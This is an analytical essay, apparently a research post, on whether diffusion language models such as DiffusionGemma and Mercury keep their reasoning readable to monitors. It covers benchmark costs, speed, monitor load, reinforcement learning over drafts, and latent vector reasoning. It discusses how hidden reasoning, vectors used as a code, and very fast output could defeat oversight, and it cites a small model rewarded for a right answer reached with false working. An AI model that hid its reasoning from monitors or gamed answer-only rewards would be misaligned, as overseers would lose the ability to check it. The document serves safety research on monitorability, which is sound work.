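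No test yet covers both Mercury 3 and the strongest models of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 family. Artificial Analysis has moved to version 5 of its index, but a later edition of its *Inception* gives no version 5 scores for Mercury 2 or 2.5 and doesn't list Mercury 3.

*Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) gives one indirect clue to where the model stands. It reports that on Inception's benchmarks, Mercury 3 also beats GLM-5.3 Flash, which scored 42 on version 4.3 of the index. If that advantage carried over to the index, Mercury 3 would have closed about three quarters of Mercury 2.5's gap to the leaders in six weeks. A jump that large is possible because Inception made the model much bigger. But Inception chose which benchmarks to publish, and Mercury 2.5 scored very low on the index despite comparing favourably with small models.

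### What diffusion itself costs

Mercury's scores can't separate the effect of diffusion from the effects of size and training data, because Inception has published little about either. DiffusionGemma allows a much cleaner comparison. Google DeepMind converted it from Gemma 4 with less than a tenth of the original training tokens, and the result can write in either way. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives scores for the original model and for both ways of writing, all with a chain of thought. It also includes Mercury 2 at high effort:

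| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.5 | 98.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 75.2 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 91.7 |
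| Varied hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 | 48.9 |
| Retail customer service (Tau2) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 | No score |
| Average of all 19 tests scored out of 100 | 81.6 | 77.4 | 72.8 | No score |

The last row, a simple average calculated from the report's scores, shows a loss of 8.8 points, or 11%. About half of the loss appears even when DiffusionGemma writes one token at a time, so the retraining probably caused that part. The other half appears only when the same network switches to diffusion. One image test exaggerates the loss because DiffusionGemma sometimes failed to mark the end of its reasoning. Without that test, the average loss is just over eight points.

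The losses are small on easy tests and large on hard ones. DiffusionGemma does about as well as Gemma 4 at school mathematics but scores 19 points lower on competition problems and 14 points lower on customer service tasks, where the model has to act as an agent. This may be partly because its reasoning is shorter. On the seven tests where the report compares length, Gemma 4 wrote 7,207 tokens on average and DiffusionGemma wrote 4,001.

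Diffusion may not always cause losses this large. Google DeepMind built its diffusion model from one designed for autoregressive writing, kept most of the design, retrained it fairly briefly and optimized it for speed. In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, Brendan O'Donoghue, a research director there who worked on the model, put the drop in quality at about 10%. He guessed that a diffusion model trained from scratch on the same tokens would do almost as well as its autoregressive counterpart. Nobody has published that comparison at the scale of the leading models.

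Size explains much more of the gap with frontier models. Gemma 4 has 25.2 billion parameters, and O'Donoghue believes the leading models have many trillions. He thinks the main obstacle to building a diffusion model that large is finding someone willing to pay for the training.

Continuous diffusion, the kind that is hardest to read, is also the furthest behind in scale. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) describes Sigma, the first large continuous diffusion model, which has 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. Sigma is competitive with masked and autoregressive models on standard mathematics and coding tests, so continuous diffusion works at this scale, but 8 billion parameters is very small by 2026 standards.

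### Why one user gets a faster answer

Companies accept a weaker diffusion model because it is fast. An autoregressive model spends most of its time on each token moving its parameters from memory to the processor, which leaves the processor mostly idle. A diffusion model works on 256 positions each time it moves its parameters.

On one Nvidia H100 chip, a denoising step of DiffusionGemma takes 13.56 milliseconds. Gemma 4 writes 204 tokens per second, so each of its forward passes takes about 4.9 milliseconds. A denoising step is therefore nearly three times as slow, but DiffusionGemma produces an average of 19.74 finished tokens per forward pass:

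Tokens per second = tokens per forward pass ÷ seconds per forward pass = 19.74 ÷ 0.01356 ≈ 1,456

DiffusionGemma is about seven times as fast as Gemma 4. A fairer comparison is with Gemma 4 using speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. Gemma 4 then generates 303 tokens per second, and DiffusionGemma is still 4.8 times as fast.

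Speed matters most for agents because they call a model many times in a row. If a task takes 40 calls, cutting each one from five seconds to one saves 160 seconds. Inception's customers also use Mercury for telephone agents, where a caller hears every delay as a pause. O'Donoghue says speed also matters for robots and phones. Google already uses text diffusion models in some products that run on the device itself, mainly for speed, and he says they also use less battery because the chip is active for less time.

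### The cost of recomputing a changing block

Diffusion saves time by doing more arithmetic per token. DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions in every pass and finishes about 20 tokens, so it processes about 13 positions per token, while an autoregressive model normally processes one.

Attention adds to this computation. An autoregressive model stores the results of its attention calculations for each token it has written and reuses them. Goedecke points out in *Strengths and limitations of diffusion language models* that a diffusion model can't do this for the block it is writing, because any token there may change in the next pass. DiffusionGemma does store results for the prompt and finished canvases, but it still has to compare every position on the current canvas with all of that context at every step.

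With a context of 100,000 tokens, one attention calculation over a 256-token canvas takes 25.6 million comparisons (256 × 100,000), so 12 steps take about 307 million. An autoregressive model needs about 25.6 million in total to write the same 256 tokens. Goedecke therefore expected diffusion models to be slow with long contexts.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* is more optimistic, because fetching stored results from memory is often the slow part with long contexts. A diffusion model fetches them about 12 times per canvas, compared with 256 times for an autoregressive model writing the same length of text. This could help agents, which build up long histories, but the developers haven't tested it under realistic traffic.

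### Many users at once

Diffusion's advantage shrinks when one chip serves many users at once. An autoregressive model can write the next token for 32 users in one pass, so it too produces many tokens each time its parameters are moved. A diffusion model serving 32 users must process 8,192 positions per pass (256 per user), and at some point the chip's computing speed becomes the limit.

In Google DeepMind's measurements, Gemma 4 with speculative decoding overtook DiffusionGemma in total output at about 32 simultaneous requests. The team hadn't tuned DiffusionGemma for serving many users, so better software could change that number. O'Donoghue considers the main drawback of diffusion to be the cost of serving many users, because a company would need more chips to handle the same traffic. He said this is why OpenAI is not pursuing the technology, though he doesn't work there and OpenAI may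 see it differently.

Inception's prices suggest that diffusion models can still be sold cheaply. Inception charges 20 cents per million tokens read and 70 cents per million written for Mercury 3, and temporarily halved both prices at launch. Constantin reports that its output tokens cost less at launch than those of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. But a young company may price its product below cost to win customers, so these prices don't prove that diffusion is cheaper to run.

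O'Donoghue expects hardware to favour diffusion in the long run, because chipmakers can add processing power more easily than they can speed up access to memory. But other companies are working on chips to make autoregressive models fast. If those chips succeed, diffusion will lose much of its appeal.

### Training diffusion models to reason

In 2025, Goedecke doubted whether diffusion models could learn to reason. Autoregressive reasoning models often correct mistakes by writing something like "Wait, I was wrong", but a diffusion model might edit out both the mistake and the correction. By 2026, this doubt was largely out of date. DiffusionGemma scores 69.1 on AIME 2026 with a chain of thought and 50.8 without one.

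Reinforcement learning produced much of this ability, and it may suit diffusion models in one respect. It generates many answers to the same problem and rewards the good ones, so it needs answers that differ. O'Donoghue has found that diffusion models give more varied answers, perhaps because the sampler adds fresh noise at every step. This variety makes them more likely to find a solution worth rewarding. DiffusionGemma went through a training stage that combined reinforcement learning with training to generate in fewer steps. That stage raised its average score on GPQA and LiveCodeBench by 10 points and increased the number of tokens per forward pass from 5 to nearly 20.

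But developers have to rebuild much of their training software to use diffusion. Many reinforcement learning methods use the exact probability of a text, which an autoregressive model can calculate directly. A diffusion model can reach the same text through a huge number of drafts, so it can usually only estimate the probability. O'Donoghue says that Google's infrastructure is so specialized for autoregressive models that his team mostly adopted existing design choices and lost some quality. A large developer would have to do this work throughout its training process before it knew whether diffusion was competitive at the frontier.

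### The case for waiting

These obstacles support the view that the legibility of diffusion models is not yet an urgent problem. O'Donoghue said in the interview that diffusion models are much smaller than the leading autoregressive models and currently lack the same dangerous capabilities. Someone who wanted help with a sophisticated attack would do better with a leading autoregressive model. DiffusionGemma also scored only 28% on the telecom customer service tasks in Tau2, so it would be unlikely to carry out a secret plan for days without being detected.

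GPT-6 Astra is a more pressing case for researchers with limited time. It is autoregressive and tied for first place on the September index. Without writing out any reasoning, it can do some tasks that take people 15 minutes or more. If reasoning in highly capable models is already becoming harder for overseers to see, diffusion isn't the cause.

This is a good argument about priorities, but it depends on the present gap. Distance from the frontier also isn't a measure of safety, because a model's rank doesn't determine what it can do. Even if diffusion models only keep level with small autoregressive models, they will become more capable every year and will eventually be able to do what worries people about today's leading models. By then, models ahead of them may have helped to build better defences, but the diffusion models' reasoning won't be any easier to read.

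### The case against waiting

Developers already give diffusion models work that affects other systems. Augment Code, which makes programming tools, uses Inception's diffusion model Mercury to summarize long coding sessions, search for tools and decide which model should handle a request. According to Inception, Mercury cut the time needed for a summary from about 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90%. The agent that continues the session then relies on that summary. If it leaves out an instruction such as "do not touch the customer database", a much stronger model may violate that instruction.

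Wide use doesn't automatically make hidden reasoning dangerous. A bad summary or a mistaken refund takes so little planning that an autoregressive model's reasoning might not reveal it either. A developer can also check a summary against the original history without knowing how the model wrote it. Readable reasoning matters most when a model is capable enough to plan and free enough to act on its plans. Customer support and search rarely meet both conditions. Browser agents come closer, and Inception advertises Mercury 3 for them.

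Speed also makes oversight harder. At 1,068 tokens per second, Mercury 3 can write 3.8 million tokens in an hour, nearly 200 times as many as a person can read at 250 words a minute. Only an automated monitor could keep up. If Mercury took 16 steps per block, a monitor that also read the most likely token at each step would have to process about 17,000 tokens per second for every agent. Companies that chose diffusion to save fractions of a second may not want to wait for a monitor, and a model running on a phone or robot may not have one at all.

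The gap may also be closing, but the evidence is mixed. Mercury 2 and 2.5 are far behind on the independent index. The best evidence of progress is Inception's results for Mercury 3 and the modest losses when DiffusionGemma was converted from an autoregressive model. Those modest losses suggest that a developer could convert a much stronger autoregressive model without losing most of its ability.

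### The best models are closed

Outsiders know least about the diffusion models whose legibility matters most. Inception doesn't release Mercury's weights, and according to Artificial Analysis, it hasn't disclosed the size of Mercury 2. Its announcements of Mercury 2.5 and Mercury 3 cover speed, price, context length and customers, but not what passes from one denoising step to the next, how many steps the models take, or whether anyone can save the drafts.

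The evidence from DiffusionGemma applies to Mercury only if Mercury also relies on little more than a few likely tokens at each position. Inception could say whether it does without publishing the model's weights, but customers can't tell from the finished text.

The audits of DiffusionGemma therefore apply directly only to a model that scores lower than Mercury 2 on most of the tests both have taken, and Inception has released two models since Mercury 2. Constantin reports that Inception used swarms of Mercury 3 agents to help improve the model itself, a kind of use that particularly worries AI safety researchers. Only Inception could have saved and read the drafts from that work, and it hasn't said whether it did.

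## Which developments would change the assessment?

The reassuring results for DiffusionGemma depend on how Google DeepMind built it. Its canvas is short, its vectors stay close to the embeddings of a few likely tokens, and it started as a model that already reasoned in text. A developer could change any of these in its next model, and heavier reinforcement learning could change how a model uses its drafts even if the design stayed the same. Other developments would make diffusion models easier to oversee.

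### Canvases that hold a whole chain of thought

Only finished text passes from one canvas to the next, so DiffusionGemma has to produce permanent text every 256 tokens. A canvas that held the whole response would remove that requirement. The response lengths below come from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* and are for runs with a chain of thought. The last column estimates total denoising steps from the report's count of forward passes.

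| Task | Average response in tokens | Canvas that would hold it | Denoising steps, all canvases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 883 | 1,024 | about 40 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 5,647 | 8,192 | about 420 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 6,445 | 8,192 | about 365 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 11,622 | 16,384 | about 915 |

A canvas four times the present size would be enough for a typical school mathematics problem, but a competition problem would need a canvas 32 times the present size.

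The effect of a longer canvas on opaque serial depth depends mainly on the number of steps, because canvas length adds only a logarithmic term to the depth of each step. If a model still needed 365 steps for an AIME problem, ran them all on one canvas, and nobody could read what passed between steps, its opaque serial depth would be more than 200 times Gemma 4's. If it finished in 12 to 16 steps, the ratio would stay at eight to ten. DiffusionGemma's current sampler would probably need many more steps on a longer canvas, because its entropy budget of 0.1 per step covers the whole canvas and doesn't grow with the number of uncertain positions.

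A longer canvas also leaves more positions undecided at once. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* compares the predictions at undecided positions to a hidden chain of thought, because the network can use plausible values there when it chooses a token elsewhere. Even if all the drafts were readable, each would be 8,192 tokens long, close to the 10,000 per pass that Sheffield and colleagues find worrying.

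Very long canvases need more computation per pass, so they would have to finish many more tokens per step to keep their speed advantage. One user with an 8,192-token canvas would make the chip process as many positions per pass as 32 users with 256-token canvases, which is about the load at which Gemma 4 overtakes DiffusionGemma in total output.

Developers could easily publish canvas length and average steps per canvas, and a rise in both would be an early warning. A direct test would be to train versions of one model with canvases of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens and give a monitor their finished responses. If the monitor missed more as the canvas grew while reasoning length stayed the same, canvas length would be the likely cause.

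### Continuous diffusion and thoughts without tokens

In continuous diffusion, words may not appear until the last step. *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman's essay from August 2026, attributes the revival of this approach to a weakness of discrete diffusion. A discrete model picks each token in a step independently, so it can mix "60 + 42" and "51 + 51" into "60 + 51". A continuous model starts from random noise that the whole canvas shares. In principle, a network called a flow map can learn to turn one sample of noise directly into "60 + 42" and another into "51 + 51", without any steps in between.

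The small number of steps that makes continuous diffusion models attractive also limits the damage to legibility. If each step added as much opaque serial depth as one of DiffusionGemma's, a continuous model that finished in four steps would have about three times Gemma 4's depth, even if its states were completely unreadable, and one that finished in a single step would have hardly any more than Gemma 4. Unreadable states would be more worrying in a model that takes many steps, which a developer might choose for hard problems.

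Continuous models also differ in how easy they are to read. Some predict a probability for every vocabulary token at each step, so an auditor can list the candidates, although the noisy vectors passed to the next step may contain more information than that list. Most published designs predict vectors directly and convert them to tokens only at the end. Some recent designs use vectors that depend on the surrounding words, or that represent a whole sentence or paragraph. An auditor can't list every possible sentence with its probability, so there is no equivalent of DiffusionGemma's short list of candidates.

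Researchers have already used such vectors for reasoning. *LaDi-RL* (2026) trains a diffusion model to refine a chain of thought as vectors, then decodes the result into text. Its developers found that a wrong answer could come from poor hidden reasoning or from poor decoding of good reasoning, so they decode each hidden thought several times and average the rewards. A person who reads only one decoded version has the same difficulty telling which of the two caused an error. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes related methods that can vary the number of denoising steps applied to a thought before decoding it.

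A decoder doesn't necessarily create a token bottleneck. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026), one part of the model plans in vectors and another can translate any intermediate plan into words. The planner never receives those words, so it can use information that the translation leaves out. To measure how much is missing, researchers could convert each vector to text, convert the text back to a vector, and make the model continue from the new vector. A large drop in accuracy would mean the text omits something the model needs.

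Continuous diffusion has not yet been shown to work well at scale. In 2023, researchers estimated that one such model needed 64 times as much computation to train as an autoregressive model of equal quality. Dieleman reports that several papers from 2026 dispute the earlier consensus that discrete diffusion works better, but no single approach has become standard. DiffusionGemma's developers chose discrete diffusion partly because continuous vectors can drift into regions that correspond to no word and produce incoherent text.

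### Training from scratch

A diffusion model trained from scratch would not inherit Gemma 4's tendency to reason in text, and developers have reasons to build one. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* attributes the model's lower scores partly to the decision not to train it from scratch with diffusion. Dieleman says that diffusion models learn more from a given amount of data than autoregressive models do, which could matter more in the longer term.

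However, a model trained from scratch would still learn from human text, and the conversion did not fully preserve Gemma 4's reasoning. Early in the retraining, the model struggled to keep a chain of thought coherent and often stuttered or looped. It reasoned well only after a long period of further training on text. The training text may therefore matter as much as the starting model.

LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, can be roughly compared with Dream, which was converted from an autoregressive model that *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) identifies as Qwen2.5-7B. Dream tends to finish its reasoning before the answer, which is consistent with the idea that conversion preserves left-to-right order, but the two models also differ in other ways. In their standard form, both pass only tokens between steps, so we can't learn from them whether a model trained from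 scratch to pass vectors would make those vectors unreadable.

Testing whether the DiffusionGemma result applies to diffusion models built from scratch would require two models of the same size, trained on the same text and both with self-conditioning, one converted and one built from scratch. Researchers could then cut each model's vectors down to eight candidates per position. If only the converted model kept its accuracy, the DiffusionGemma result would be weak evidence about models built from scratch.

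### Rewarding the answer and reinforcing every draft

Reinforcement learning could make any diffusion model's drafts less readable, because a reward based only on the final answer doesn't compare the drafts with real text, as ordinary diffusion training does.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*, applied such a reward to the whole series of drafts. They treat each denoising step as an act of thinking and explicitly allow incomplete or ungrammatical drafts along the way. Training on mathematics works like this:

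1. The model writes 16 responses to the same problem.
2. A program checks only the final answers and gives each response a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. Each response receives an advantage, A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Training makes every choice in a response with a positive advantage more likely, at every denoising step, and every choice in the others less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. All the drafts of a correct answer get the same credit, including any that contributed nothing.

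For LLaDA, the choices include which blanks to fill as well as which tokens to put there. Huang and colleagues added a small module that gives each blank i a score hᵢ. The sampler then picks positions u₁, u₂ and so on, one after another, with probability

P(u₁, …, u_K) = Πₖ exp(h_uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ),

where each sum runs over the blanks not yet picked. If three blanks have values of exp(h) equal to 6, 3 and 1, the chance of picking the first and then the second is 6/10 × 3/4, or 45%. Training adjusts these scores along with the word predictions.

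| Test | LLaDA | After this training |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.3% | 88.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 38.9% | 44.6% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 39.6% | 59.1% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 40.2% | 51.6% |

A smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues is more informative about legibility. They froze LLaDA's word predictions and trained only the module that chooses the order in which words are filled in. With 64 steps, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47% to 69%. The order can therefore have a large effect on accuracy, and the finished text doesn't record it.

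The learned order was sometimes easy to understand. SEDD, a 400-million-parameter model trained the same way on 4×4 Sudoku, filled the easy cells before the hard ones, which it had not done after ordinary training. On mathematics problems, LLaDA tended to write key numbers and symbols first and complete the sentences around them later. Someone who could read the drafts might follow this kind of reasoning quite well.

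Another of SEDD's responses reached the right answer with working that doesn't support it. In the problem, a 200-gigabyte download runs at 2 gigabytes per minute until a 20-minute restart interrupts it at 40%, and it then has to begin again. The total time is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. In successive drafts, the model's predicted answer went from 70 to 120 to 160. When 160 first appeared, the working above it included "100+40=80". The model then revised the working but kept the answer, and its finished text includes the false equation 200/0.6 = 120. A reward that checks only the answer would give this response full marks, so training with that reward can reinforce such working, though this is only one response from a very small model.

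The main LLaDA scores provide less evidence about large-scale parallel thinking than the method's name suggests. The model wrote 256 tokens in 256 steps, in blocks of eight, so it filled one token per step and could vary the order only within each block. Huang and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model because it brought little benefit. In longer training, leaving it out would remove one limit on any drift away from ordinary language.

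In *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026) refined the idea by using the model's own confidence in each token, rather than an extra module, to reward the order in which it fills in tokens. They raised LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1% with responses of up to 512 tokens. A comparable method that rewarded only the choice of tokens reached 84.8%, so training the order added a few points.

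Other methods try to credit the steps that contributed to the answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how good an unfinished draft is by having the model complete it in a single step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) describes SAPO, which rewards the progress between two steps. Neither reward requires the draft to make sense to a person, but auditors could reuse the estimates to find the steps at which an answer improved.

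DiffusionGemma's drafts remained readable after reinforcement learning. The training nearly halved the length of its responses, whereas it often lengthens the reasoning of autoregressive models. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* says that further training keeps making the model faster even after the rewards stop rising. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep training well after the answers stop improving.

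None of these projects measured how well a monitor could read the results. A developer could measure this by saving copies of the model throughout reinforcement learning and testing each one. The training would be making the model harder to read if cutting the vectors to a few candidates harmed later copies more than earlier ones, or if a monitor caught less from the same drafts in later copies.

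### Hybrids that reason one token at a time

A hybrid model could write its reasoning autoregressively and use diffusion only for the answer. DiffusionGemma can already write both ways, and it does better on hard problems when it writes one token at a time. Its developers suggest choosing the method based on a request's difficulty and how quickly the user needs a reply, but they have not published a test of a hybrid.

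A hybrid that wrote its reasoning one token at a time and its answer by diffusion would restore most of the legibility but give up most of the speed, because most of a long response is reasoning. On seven tests, DiffusionGemma averaged 5,184 tokens when it wrote one token at a time with a chain of thought and 1,025 without one, so roughly 4,160 tokens were reasoning. Writing those at 204 tokens per second takes about 20 seconds, and writing the answer by diffusion takes less than one. The hybrid would therefore need about 21 seconds, compared with 25 for fully autoregressive writing and less than three for diffusion throughout.

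Dieleman notes that developers increasingly use diffusion models for speculative decoding, in which the diffusion model drafts text and an autoregressive model checks it. In the standard version, the check ensures that the final text follows the same probabilities as the autoregressive model's own writing, so it is no harder to read. But good systems of this kind finish only three to six tokens per forward pass, while DiffusionGemma finishes about 20.

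Some hybrids divide the work the other way round. In *Beyond the Sequentiality Bottleneck*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to propose several plans and an autoregressive model to pick one and write the answer. The pair solved 31% of the problems on a trip-planning test, compared with 21% for the original diffusion model and 12% for the autoregressive model. The planner can send its plans as text or as internal vectors. Cai and colleagues recommend vectors as a way to share the planner's "thoughts" before it puts them into imperfect language. With vectors, the autoregressive model may write a readable answer based on a plan that people can't read.

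Overseers would need to know which part of a hybrid system does the reasoning and what it passes on. Running the same system with text plans and with vector plans would show how much the unreadable vectors add.

### Reading drafts and translating vectors

A comparison of what a monitor catches with and without saved drafts would show whether the drafts improve oversight, but nobody has published one. Researchers could also build tools that cut the reading to a practical amount. Engels and colleagues suggest generating descriptions automatically, such as "the model wrote 3, computed the next terms, then replaced 3 with Gold". Such a summary can leave out a detail that the monitor needs. They also suggest restarting the generation process many times from the same intermediate step. If 19 of 20 restarts from step 5 gave the same answer but only half of those from step 4 did, something between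 the two steps probably settled the answer.

Reading drafts is not enough when a model passes on vectors with no obvious words in them. Engels and colleagues hope two recent techniques will help with these models. A natural language autoencoder turns an internal vector into a written description, then tries to rebuild the vector from that description. A closer match to the original indicates that the description captured more of it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors, such as whether that model is thinking about deleting a file.

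Engels and colleagues suggest trying both on diffusion models but report no results with either. The closest evidence comes from CODI, an autoregressive model that compresses its chain of thought into a few vectors. Researchers have read intermediate results from those vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to a vector to show which tokens it makes most likely. Replacing the vectors also changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. DiffusionGemma already receives vectors as part of its normal input, so it might suit another technique, the patchscope, which inserts a vector into a different prompt and has the model describe it in words.

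A fluent description of a model's vectors may still be wrong. A strict test would rebuild the vectors from the descriptions and have the model continue from them. If it solved as many problems as before, the descriptions would contain most of what it needs to solve them. Researchers would also have to replace words in the descriptions with synonyms, in case the wording had become a code, and test models they had trained to hide a plan.

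### Would developers give up readable states?

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (Arike, 2025) collects reasons for and against a shift to models that reason in long chains of vectors. Arike sets the threshold for such models at 10,000 large operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, without readable text in between. The deepest open transformer Arike knew of performed about 470 per forward pass. A diffusion model of that depth with unreadable states would pass the threshold at 22 denoising steps per canvas. It would stay below the threshold at 12 to 16 steps and be far above it at 48.

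The main argument for a shift is that writing a token discards most of what the network has computed. The argument is especially strong for diffusion, where this loss occurs at every position in every step. Self-conditioning and similar methods already address this loss. DiffusionGemma needs only a few candidates per position, so preserving more information may bring smaller gains than a vector's raw capacity suggests. Arike also mentions that a narrow channel may help a network, because its early layers don't have to process everything the last layers produced.

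Arike argues that models may not shift away from reasoning in natural language, because it may be a stable optimum. Developers have vast amounts of written reasoning to train on, and nothing similar in vectors. Most useful output also has to be text, so a model that reasoned in another form would have to translate. The argument also applies to diffusion models, which learn from the same writing and have to turn every canvas into text. Continuous diffusion weakens it a little, since developers can turn any text into vector training data by adding noise to its embeddings. But training on this data teaches a model to recover text from vectors, which doesn't by itself teach it to invent a more efficient language for thought.

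Arike's argument about training efficiency largely does not apply to diffusion models. In a recurrent model, each hidden state depends on the one before, so training on a text of 1,000 tokens can require 1,000 computations in sequence. A diffusion model's developers can blank out or randomize half the tokens in a text and train the network to restore them, without first running the earlier denoising steps. Self-conditioning typically adds one extra forward pass on some training examples. Arike's point that deeper computation slows training runs also largely does not apply, because a diffusion model gets its extra depth by repeating steps when it generates text.

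Training that never runs through a long chain of steps removes an obstacle to unreadable reasoning, but it also puts little direct pressure on the network to develop a code that people can't read. Reinforcement learning over whole trajectories restores some of that pressure. But Huang and colleagues calculate the training signal separately at each step, and their model passes tokens between steps, so the signal can't directly change a vector to suit later steps.

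Arike also argues against vector reasoning on the grounds that nobody had made it work at scale. But commercial diffusion language models exist, so a company that wants less readable states could start from a working system and change one part at a time.

Readable reasoning also has business value, because developers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, to detect misuse and to train later models. A reader commenting on Arike's post added that a model can learn from its mistakes by studying its own written reasoning. But a diffusion model can show customers a tidy chain of thought while nobody reads its drafts, so commercial pressure protects the finished text much better than what passes between steps. Arike doubts that companies would keep reasoning readable for long if vector reasoning turned out to be much more capable. Engels and colleagues call the outcome an open question,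 and think that moving away from language altogether would take a lot of training pressure.

Given these arguments, a gradual decline in readability seems more likely than a sudden one. Developers could pass on slightly richer vectors, train longer on rewards and enlarge the canvas, each time for a small gain in speed or accuracy. Repeating the audit on every release would catch a decline even if no single change made it obvious.

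### If autoregressive models become harder to read

Autoregressive models, especially looped ones, may move in the same direction. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) applies the reward for a correct answer to the hidden computation in every loop, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning applies it only to the last. Huang and colleagues do something similar with denoising steps, but a looped model produces no drafts to read.

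The difference between the two kinds of model would narrow if autoregressive models did more hidden computation before each token. For example, if Gemma 4 ran all its layers four times per token, DiffusionGemma's hidden computation, over 16 steps with unreadable states, would be about 2.5 times as deep as Gemma 4's instead of ten times. DiffusionGemma would be no easier to read, however, so audits should compare a new diffusion model with both its newest autoregressive rival and a fixed reference such as the current Gemma 4.
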